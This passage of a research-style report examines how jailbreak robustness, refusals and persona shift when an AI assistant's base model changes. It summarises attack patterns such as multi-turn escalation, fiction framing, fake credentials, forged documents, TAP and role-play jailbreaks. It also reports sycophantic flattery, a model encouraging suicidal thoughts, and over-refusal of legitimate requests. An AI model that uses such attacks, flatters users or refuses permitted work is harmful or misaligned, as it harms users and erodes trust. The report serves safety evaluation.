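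Size is also a poor guide to robustness in other comparisons. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models tended to be more robust, but with only seven models the correlation (−0.64) could be due to chance. Attacks worked 62.0% of the time on Mistral 7B, compared with 30.8% on a Llama model less than half its size. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large public red-teaming competition in which GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than GPT-4o, despite being about ten times larger.

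Larger models in the same family aren't always harder to jailbreak. *JailBound* (2026) tested several sizes each of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma, and in each family a middle-sized model was easier to jailbreak than both smaller and larger ones. This could be because a small model may not interpret a disguised request well enough to give a harmful answer and a large one may detect the disguise, while a middle-sized model can interpret the request but doesn't detect the intent. The paper itself attributes the pattern more generally to a mix of scale, architecture and alignment.

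### From one release to the next

Comparisons between successive releases are closer to what a developer faces when it replaces a model, although few developers say whether the base model changed. OpenAI's results have gone both ways. The improvement that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on cyber jailbreaks extends to other harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the refusal rates, along with those of two cheaper models released later that month:

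| Jailbreak attempts refused | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

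The older models' scores are low partly because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models. It then tested every model without its production safeguards. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. The published rates combine both halves, so some of the improvement may come from training on data from the other attacker. But Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several turns and were quite different from those used in training.

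These gains are more likely to come from better training than from greater capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits new robustness training techniques and mentions regression tests against jailbreaks found earlier. Luna's results also support this explanation. OpenAI places Luna below Astra's Critical level in cybersecurity and gives it the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models, yet it refused far more jailbreak attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. It even did better than GPT-6 Sol on cyber requests, although OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

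From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, refusals rose by about 10 points for severe violence but halved for high-risk biology. Both changes are larger than the margins of error, but they may be due as much to the test as to the models, because the attackers may have worked harder on one model's weaknesses than on the other's.

A clearer decline came with GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of safe answers on a set of known jailbreaks, after removing examples that every model handled safely:

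| Variant | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Thinking | 95.9% | 97.5% |

The share of Instant's answers that were unsafe rose from 2.4% to 12.2%, while Thinking improved in the same release. OpenAI found that some of the answers marked unsafe were grading errors. The rest appeared to be a real regression on requests for help with illicit activities, which OpenAI planned to investigate for future updates. It doesn't say how many were grading errors, so the true size of the regression is unknown.

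Instant also became much better at resisting a different kind of attack, malicious instructions hidden in emails. Its score on one test rose from 57.5% to 99.7%. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle new attacks. Still, a team that looked only at this result could have concluded that the new model was more robust in general.

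OpenAI's coding models later showed a similar but smaller decline. OpenAI reports that safe answers to jailbreaks fell from 96.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 93.3% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which doubled the share of unsafe answers. The company accepted the lower score because it didn't expect people to use the model for general conversation.

### Why one jailbreak score isn't enough

The result of a comparison can depend on which attacks a developer includes. Microsoft AI divides its 9,500 jailbreak prompts into three classes. The simplest make a single change to a harmful request, the next combine several changes, and the most sophisticated use search or a conversation over several turns. These are the attack success rates:

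| Class of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single change | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Combined changes | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Search or several turns | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

For MAI-Thinking-1, the most sophisticated attacks worked six times as often as the simplest. The differences between models were much smaller, at most about 7 points within any class of attack. GPT-5.4 did best against combined changes and worst against the other two classes. The other companies' models had their own safety filters in place, which may have lowered their attack success rates.

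Independent tests by Franco show why the kind of attack also matters when comparing releases. He tried to obtain 7,826 kinds of harmful answer from Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful. He tested each model with both an adaptive search, in which an attacker model kept rewriting its prompt in response to the answers, and a single attempt at persuasion.

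| Attack success | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single persuasive prompt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fable 5 was more robust to jailbreaks than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least robust. Much of Fable 5's advantage against adaptive search came from replying less often, to 56.1% of attempts compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, the two models' success rates were almost the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%. For persuasion attacks, success rates still differed clearly across all three models when only attempts that got a reply were counted.

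The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than it looks, because the attacker changed too. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker model, but Franco used a newer one for Fable 5.1 because the earlier attacker was no longer the strongest available. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attackers succeed more often, and that success correlates most closely with high scores in subjects such as psychology. A better attacker could therefore be especially good at persuasion, which is where Fable 5.1 did worst. Testing Fable 5 again with the new attacker would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

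A developer can't tell from a new base model's capability whether the finished assistant will be easier or harder to jailbreak. It has to test the old and new assistants with the same attackers and judges, and report the results for each class of attack separately. Prompts that worked on the old assistant are a useful start, but they can miss weaknesses that came with the new model's skills, so the developer also needs attackers that adapt to the new model.

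## Why do persona and tone have to be set again?

A new assistant can match the old one on refusals and jailbreaks and still sound different. Developers tune how warm and formal it is, how long its answers are, how much it flatters the user, and how it words a refusal. A team can't fully settle these traits in advance, because they depend on the characters the base model has learned to imitate as well as on the rewards in post-training. They are also hard to test, because a model that has become slightly cold or fawning can score as well as before on every benchmark.

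### From a style guide to a reward

Microsoft AI began with a written style guide for MAI-Thinking-1. Under the guide, the model should be warm without being sycophantic, keep a professional tone unless the user wants something playful, and lay out its responses so readers can scan them quickly. It should also use few emojis, never as a sign-off, and skip flattering introductions.

To train the model on this guide, Microsoft collected everyday prompts from Copilot logs, vendors and Arena, a public site where people compare models. It left out coding, science and complicated instructions. Judge models gave each answer 2 for no style problems, 1 for minor ones and 0 for major ones. Microsoft found that this coarse scale worked better than finer scales or a separate rubric for each prompt. It let the judge interpret the guide to suit the prompt and made the scores harder for the model to exploit.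 The style judges score an answer only after it has passed the safety checks and any checks a program can make, such as whether it meets a word limit.

Judge models also tend to reward longer answers and more formatting. To keep answers from growing during training, Microsoft works out a range of acceptable lengths for each context and penalizes answers outside it. If the range for a simple question were 30 to 150 words, the model would lose reward for writing either five words or 400. Penalizing only long answers could have taught the model to be curt.

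Parts of this system depend on the base model. Microsoft looks for extra style prompts in areas where its model does badly, and a new base model may do badly in different areas. It also built its reward model from a post-trained version of the same base model. A new base model could therefore lead to a new reward model with slightly different scores, though Microsoft doesn't say whether it rebuilds the reward model each time. Prompted judges are easier to change late in the process because they need no new human ratings.

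The same rewards can affect a stronger model differently. For some prompts, including those that test instruction following, Microsoft ranks its rewards by importance. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and general quality affects training only when all of them tie on the more important score. Suppose each group has eight answers and the more important score is pass or fail. If each answer passes 90% of the time, all eight tie on about 43% of prompts. At 99%, they tie on about 92%, so the quality score affects more than twice as many prompts. Microsoft's actual scores are finer than pass or fail and would tie less often. Microsoft also limits the effect by keeping only instruction-following prompts that are difficult but solvable for its model, and it would have to select them again for a stronger one.

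Meta used a simpler method for Llama 3 in 2024. It wrote guidelines for the tone of refusals, applied them to new safety data, and rewrote older examples to match, partly by machine and partly by hand. A classifier then checked the tone of the model's safety answers. A team can reuse these training examples, but they may not produce the same tone on another base model.

### Characters learned in pretraining

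Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one explanation for this in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a base model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, including real people, fictional characters and other AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

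Marks and colleagues' main evidence is that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it also began to say it wanted to harm people. The same kind of training did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that unrequested security holes suggest a malicious or careless character, while requested ones suggest only someone following instructions. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this theory explains.

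The theory treats training examples as evidence about the Assistant's character, so one can sketch it with Bayes' rule:

P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character)

The last term is the starting probability, which comes from pretraining. Suppose a base model associates the assistant's role with two characters, a candid adviser (90%) and a flatterer (10%). The adviser would open an answer with "Great question!" 20% of the time, and the flatterer 60%. Training on one answer with that opening raises the flatterer's probability from 10% to 25%. On a base model that started at 70% and 30%, the same example would raise the flatterer's probability to 56%.

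Thousands of examples would normally outweigh such a difference in starting probabilities, provided they show the adviser and the flatterer behaving differently. Where the examples fit both characters equally well, the starting probabilities still determine which one the model adopts. Those probabilities could vary a lot between base models. Microsoft tries to remove AI-generated text from its pretraining data, whereas the developers of Qwen2 added text from earlier Qwen models. A recipe that makes one of these base models suitably polite could leave the other stiff or effusive.

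### A direction for the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters inside the models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the model's internal activations for each role and calculated the directions in which the roles differed most.

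The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and reviewers and consultants were at the other, close to the model's default manner. The team then defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation in the default manner minus the average across the roles.

To see whether the axis existed before post-training, researchers took it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the base models. They pushed the activations towards the Assistant end while each base model completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. When the sentence began "I would describe myself as", both models' completions included more traits such as friendly and kind. Gemma's also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less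 creative and curious. The base models evidently already contained helpful characters, which differed between the two models.

The finished assistants differed too. Gemma's default character was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to pensive and educational, and Llama's to patient and diplomatic. Three companies made these models with different pretraining data and recipes, so the comparison can't show which caused the differences. For sycophancy, the recipe seems to matter far more than the pretraining data, since the 29-model study described earlier found that a base model had almost none of its released version's pattern of giving in to users.

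Post-training also ties the model only loosely to its default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models they tested stayed close to their default character during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

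The researchers limited this drift by setting a floor on the model's position along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the floor. The formula adds back the shortfall if the position is below τ and otherwise changes nothing. With the best settings, this cut harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a character by nearly 60%, without reducing ability scores. But the researchers had to choose the settings for each model. They applied the floor to layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, with a separately calculated axis and floor for each. A team using this method would have to recalibrate it for a new base model.

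The drift in these experiments happened within conversations, while the network stayed fixed. Training can also change a model's character permanently, and OpenAI has documented two cases where this happened by accident.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Its *Model Release Notes* described subtle changes meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

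OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes combined in the update, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

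Some invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If two changes each shift 15% of the weight towards user approval, the candid answer scores higher when the team tests either change alone. With both, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, and training makes answers like it more common.

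Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The small number of users who received the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the expert testers who talked to the model explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test. OpenAI chose to follow the good scores despite the testers' unease, and released the model.

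By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over personality problems, even when A/B tests and other metrics look good.

OpenAI describes such updates as new post-training and does not mention replacing the base model. The case is therefore strong evidence that tone is fragile, but not that a new base model changes it. User ratings, the kind of measurement a team retuning a new model would rely on, were used in both the training that caused the problem and the A/B test that failed to reveal it.

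### How goblins spread through later models

In the second accident, ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI eventually found that most of the mentions came from "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as other answers.

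The reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. Yet as goblins became more common in answers with that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI also found many answers containing goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, so that model was learning the habit from examples as well.

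OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

Goblins are harmless, but a habit of flattering or hedging could spread the same way. A team that reuses its old recipe on a new base model also reuses any odd habits in the data, and may wrongly blame the new base model for them.

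### The reaction to GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The blogger Willison (2025) wrote that users lost access to the older models as soon as they received the new one. The Independent reported that many complained GPT-5 was not warm or friendly enough. By 12 August, OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for all paying users. OpenAI (2026) said that some of them had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's manner.

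Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a personality warmer than GPT-5's but less annoying to most users than GPT-4o's. The company then added small touches, such as "Good question" or "Great start". In a statement quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025), OpenAI said it had found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests.

This case did follow a change of model, and it shows that users can reject a more capable model because of its manner, but not that the base model was responsible. OpenAI had been working to reduce sycophancy since April, which could have made GPT-5 cooler in tone on any base model. Some users would probably have objected to any replacement for a model they were attached to.

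OpenAI kept adjusting the tone of later models. Its release notes list these changes for the first half of 2026:

| Date | Model | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
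| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |

OpenAI made the January change through the system prompt. These updates are frequent, which suggests that each model needed its own corrections and that OpenAI does not finish tuning tone before release.

### When a change of tone affects safety

Adjustments to persona and tone can affect more than style. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini meant to improve the length of answers, but withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The company didn't explain how a change to length had caused this.

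Warmth has a better-documented cost. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations with AI assistants and had a model rewrite the answers in a warmer style while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five assistants on the result, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. They then compared each with its original on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models made more mistakes, especially with sad or mistaken users:

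| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

As a check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold and warm answers may have differed in more than warmth, but fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to have caused the mistakes.

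The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A team that made its assistant warmer late in development would miss the problem unless it also tested questions from users who are upset or wrong. The effect may depend on the size of the change, since OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy after its much smaller change to GPT-5.

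Role-play is a more direct risk. In the jailbreak tests by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, models gave harmful answers to plain harmful questions 0.5% to 4.5% of the time, depending on the model. When the prompt also told the model to play a character likely to comply, the rate rose to 65.3% to 88.5%. An assistant that takes on characters more readily may be more entertaining, but it could also be easier to attack.

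Safety changes also affect tone. Fortune (2026) reported that some GPT-4o users found GPT-5.2 less warm, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kinds of relationships those users had formed with the older model. GPT-5.2 could still answer most of their questions, but the safeguards that protected vulnerable users made it feel distant to others.

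A stiff manner can affect the measured refusal rate. In RefusalBench, the rate depended heavily on whether partly helpful answers counted as refusals, so a new base model that writes more guarded answers could appear to refuse more often. Microsoft AI scores engagement and style separately, which can help a team distinguish a refusal problem from a stiff manner. If the engagement score falls, the team needs to correct the refusals. If only the style score falls, it can change the wording and leave the refusal threshold alone.

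## Which safety work carries over from an earlier checkpoint?

A team that has tuned an assistant on an intermediate checkpoint can reuse some of its safety work when the final base model arrives. Work that sets out how an assistant should behave carries over because it doesn't depend on any one network. The team usually has to redo anything based on a particular model's answers, weaknesses or internal activations.

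| Work | After a change of base model |
|---|---|
| Policies, harm categories, training code | Keep |
| Harmful and borderline prompts | Keep, and add harder ones |
| Judge models | Keep, but check them on the new model's answers |
| Known patterns of attack | Keep |
| Attacks optimised against the old model | Keep as regression tests, and search for new ones |
| Preference pairs made from the old model's answers | Mostly replace |
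| Probes fitted to the old model's activations | Refit |

Developers have documented their practice on borderline prompts, attacks and preference pairs. The advice on judges and probes is an inference from smaller experiments.

### Prompts last longer than answers

Microsoft AI carries its "do-not-refuse" collection from one generation of data to the next, which is the clearest documented case of reuse. The collection can be reused because its questions, such as how to store bleach, are harmless whichever model answers them.

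Preference pairs go out of date faster, because their answers usually come from the model in training or a recent version of it. Reusing them on a newer model makes the training off-policy, meaning the model learns from another model's answers rather than ones it would write itself (on-policy). Suppose an old checkpoint sometimes wrote a fake bank message when asked, and raters preferred a refusal. A newer model might decline in its first sentence and then supply the message anyway as a "training example". Training on the old pair would teach the newer model to avoid an answer it no longer gives, and the pair contains no example of its new mistake.

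In 2024, Meta's vision team for Llama 3 kept only recent batches of human preference data for DPO and dropped those that had become too off-policy, for example "if the base pre-trained model is changed". This is direct evidence that a large developer discards some post-training data when the base model changes, although the data was for answers about images, not refusals.

A team can keep the old prompts and have the new model answer them, but people or judge models then have to compare the new answers. Old answers can be a useful starting point for SFT. Microsoft used an older model's reasoning traces this way before resuming RL on a newer base model.

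Teams may also need to recheck their judges on the final model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored fine-tuned Llama models with one judge for harmfulness and another for compliance. The two scores agreed more closely on larger models. On a model with 1 billion parameters, harmfulness often fell during fine-tuning while compliance rose. The paper suggests that small models' less coherent answers may affect the judges. If so, a team that validated its judge on a weak checkpoint can't assume the same error rate on the final model.

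Even when safety tests from an earlier checkpoint can be reused, their earlier results don't apply to the final model. *RAS* (2026), which proposes a way to check refusals from a model's internal activations, notes that each further-trained checkpoint brings "a renewed evaluation burden".

### Old attacks as regression tests

Microsoft's red-teamers tested successive versions of MAI-Thinking-1 and found six attack patterns that different testers rediscovered on different checkpoints. In one, the attacker begins with an innocent pretext and escalates over several turns. Others include presenting the request as fiction, claiming a professional credential, forging an official-looking document, and repeatedly asking the model to expand or reformat an answer it had hedged. Microsoft concludes that the patterns last even if individual prompts do not, and it now uses them as a checklist when collecting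 prompts and writing judging rubrics for later models.

Individual attack prompts take more work to carry over. Independent testers found the model weak against Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which an attacker model tries many versions of a prompt and develops the most promising ones. Microsoft responded with a pipeline that generates realistic harmful scenarios, rewrites them with attack templates, and refines the results against the current model until they reliably make it fail. A team could reuse the scenarios and templates on a new base model but would have to repeat the refinement.

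Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it on jailbreaks from previous testing periods, then ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attacker models. The old jailbreaks act as a regression test, which checks whether a known weakness has come back.

Passing a regression test is weak evidence of general robustness, because the test contains only attacks that worked on an earlier model. Suppose each attack has an independent 10% chance of working on each of two models, one old and one new. Testers try 1,000 attacks on the old model and keep the roughly 100 that work. On those, the old model's attack success rate is 100% and the new model's is about 10%, so the new model looks ten times as robust even though the two are equally vulnerable. OpenAI's second step, which uses new attacks, is therefore necessary.

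### Probes and safety directions

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, for example to detect harmful requests. Related methods identify a direction in the activations that is associated with refusing, then strengthen it.

*LLM-VA* (2026) gives a reason to expect that safety tools fitted to an earlier checkpoint will need refitting. Its method edits a model's weights so that the decision to answer depends more closely on the model's internal signal of whether the request is safe. Editing one layer changes the inputs to later layers, which shifts the directions the method relies on, so it has to find them again after every round of edits. Further pretraining changes weights throughout the network, so a probe fitted to an intermediate checkpoint could easily be inaccurate on the final model.

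However, some safety directions work across models. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) extracted one from each of two Qwen2.5 assistants, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and applied it to the other model. Both models improved on safety benchmarks without a significant loss of ability, and the smaller model became safer with the larger one's direction than with its own. The swap was possible only because the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions. *RAS* also reuses a direction, comparing related models with one aligned reference model, but it builds a new reference for each model family.

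A team could therefore try its old probe on the new base model before replacing it, but it would need labelled prompts to test the probe, and it could use the same prompts to fit a new one. In the over-refusal study described earlier, Zhang and colleagues fitted their classifiers with only 200 prompts, and any team could keep that many for the next model.

### Moving the tuned behaviour itself

Some researchers try to avoid retraining by copying the effect of post-training from one base model to another. They subtract the old base model's weights from the old assistant's and add the difference to the new base model:

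θ(new assistant) = θ(new base) + [θ(old assistant) − θ(old base)]

Each θ is the full list of a model's weights. The subtraction works weight by weight, so all the models need the same layer arrangement, dimensions and tokenizer. Checkpoints from one training run normally meet these conditions, but a new generation of models may not.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, took the difference between Meta's Llama 3 assistant and its base model and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model. These are some of the results for the versions with 70 billion parameters:

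| Test | Llama 3 assistant | Llama 3.1 base plus difference | Llama 3.1 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.3 | 92.3 | 95.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| Tool use (API Bank) | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

On average, the merged model gained nothing from its newer base. It reached about 95% of the Llama 3.1 assistant's performance, a result Cao and colleagues emphasise, but the older assistant had already reached 95%. There may have been little to gain, since the Llama 3.1 base model scored lower than its predecessor on most of these tests before post-training. The method did work well as a way to keep old abilities using little compute.

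None of the 12 tests measures refusals. The Llama 3 assistant had been through Meta's safety training, so the difference must have included the effects of that training, but the results don't show whether those effects carried over.

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on material it had not seen, then added the usual post-training difference. This is closer to what a team faces when its base model is still changing. The merged models correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the new material, while the ordinary assistants answered none. Instruction following held up, but the 8-billion-parameter version lost 9 points on a coding test and 11 on a tool-use test. Cao and colleagues suggest several possible causes: imperfect transfer, variation in the tests, or the lack of a final stage that lowers the learning rate. Even a 1-point shift in a frontier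 model's over-refusal rate would be serious.

They also propose a rule for predicting a merged model's score:

new assistant's score ≈ new base's score + old assistant's score − old base's score

This rule explains over 99% of the variation in more than 500 results for each model size. But the scores range from near 0 to above 90, so a rule can explain most of the variation and still make large errors on individual tests. For API Bank, it predicts 13.3 + 85.2 − 37.9 = 60.6, but the merged model scored 82.9. Such a rule isn't precise enough for a team to skip testing refusal rates.

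### How far apart can the checkpoints be?

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried the same subtraction on checkpoints from a single training run. They fine-tuned five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, then added each resulting difference to the other checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K scores for the final base model after they added the differences from the four earlier checkpoints:

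| Source of the difference | Difference added | Then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 steps into pretraining | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| 600,000 steps into pretraining | 17.3% | 78.7% |
| End of pretraining, 929,000 steps | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Halfway through midtraining | 77.1% | 77.2% |

The final base model scored 65.5% without any of these changes and 75.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the differences from the two earliest checkpoints badly damaged the model. The difference from the end of pretraining helped, but less than ordinary fine-tuning. Only the difference from midtraining worked as well as fine-tuning the final model.

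Lin and colleagues found that the method works best between models that are linearly connected, meaning that mixtures of their weights also perform well. Midtraining seems to have changed OLMo 2 enough to weaken this connection. If refusals behave similarly, a team could transfer them from a late midtraining checkpoint but not from one in the middle of pretraining.

Fine-tuning after the transfer repaired even the damaged models and gave scores 2 to 3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Part of this gain may come from extra training, because each difference already reflected one round of fine-tuning on the same data. Still, a team could apply an old difference to the final base model and then fine-tune it.

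Some behaviours may also transfer more easily than others. Lin and colleagues added the changes from OLMo 2's complete post-training to the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. The checkpoint's instruction-following score rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, fairly close to the released assistant's 75.6%. Its score on GSM8K maths problems rose only from 24.4% to 40.2%, against the assistant's 85.3%. Refusing is arguably more like following instructions than doing mathematics, so it might transfer well, but Lin and colleagues ran no refusal or other safety tests.

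*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents another way to move fine-tuning between model versions and urges developers to keep validating the updated models. A team that moved its refusals by subtraction would save training time but would still have to run every safety test on the result.

### Small safety modules

Instead of moving all of post-training, a team could keep its safety training in a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights W₀ and trains a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A:

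W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 16 columns, the correction has less than 1% as many numbers to train.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, published in October 2025, tested LoRA modules as safety patches. The researchers trained one for each of three assistants, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and no general data:

| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, patched | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, patched |
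|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05% | 7.80% | 70.43% | 69.47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30% | 0.45% | 54.48% | 53.49% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70% | 7.15% | 56.81% | 53.36% |

Training all of Llama's weights on the same examples cut attack success to 0.05%, but the model's general knowledge score fell to 9.34%. Inspection also showed that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. The paper argues that a LoRA patch does less damage because it changes the network in directions largely perpendicular to those the model already uses.

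The researchers also added patches in three rounds, each for a new group of jailbreaks. Attack success against Qwen fell to 32.55%, then 21.70%, then 14.55%, while its abilities barely changed. This is useful to a team that keeps finding new attacks on one model. The researchers call the patches "plug-and-play", but they didn't move any of them to a new base model in these experiments. They also didn't test directly for over-refusal, which a general knowledge score would reveal only in extreme cases.

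A LoRA patch is a difference in weights, so the limits Lin and colleagues found probably apply to it too. Their experiment with languages is the closest test of moving a narrow adjustment between models. They fine-tuned the Llama 3 assistant separately for three languages and added each resulting weight difference to the Llama 3.1 assistant. The Llama 3.1 assistant's score on a knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. In Sinhala it fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3. Similarly, if a new base model no longer has the weakness that an old safety patch corrected, the patch might only add needless refusals.

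Two methods from 2026 avoid training a patch, and their developers measured over-refusal. In one of them, *ALIGNBEAM*, an aligned model helps a base model choose the beginning of each answer, even if the two models use different vocabularies. On one set of harmful requests, combining a search over candidate openings with three steps of this help raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 17.5% to 92.7%. Over-refusal on hard borderline prompts was about 20%, regardless of how much weight the aligned model had. A developer could use last year's assistant to guide this year's base model, but the base model would probably inherit the old assistant's mistakes about which requests are harmful.

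*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tests a training-free patch on many fine-tuned checkpoints, including 14 with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In the paper's examples, patched models refuse harmful requests they had answered before the patch, and one answers a harmless question about Shrek that it had refused. According to the paper, these examples don't replace results on the full tests.

### One recipe on successive checkpoints

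None of these transfer experiments shows how much a team's refusal settings change if it repeats the same training on each new checkpoint. Researchers have studied how ability changes in this setting since at least 2024. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from across the pretraining of OLMo-1B, training some copies on single tasks, with up to 6,000 examples each, and others on general instructions.

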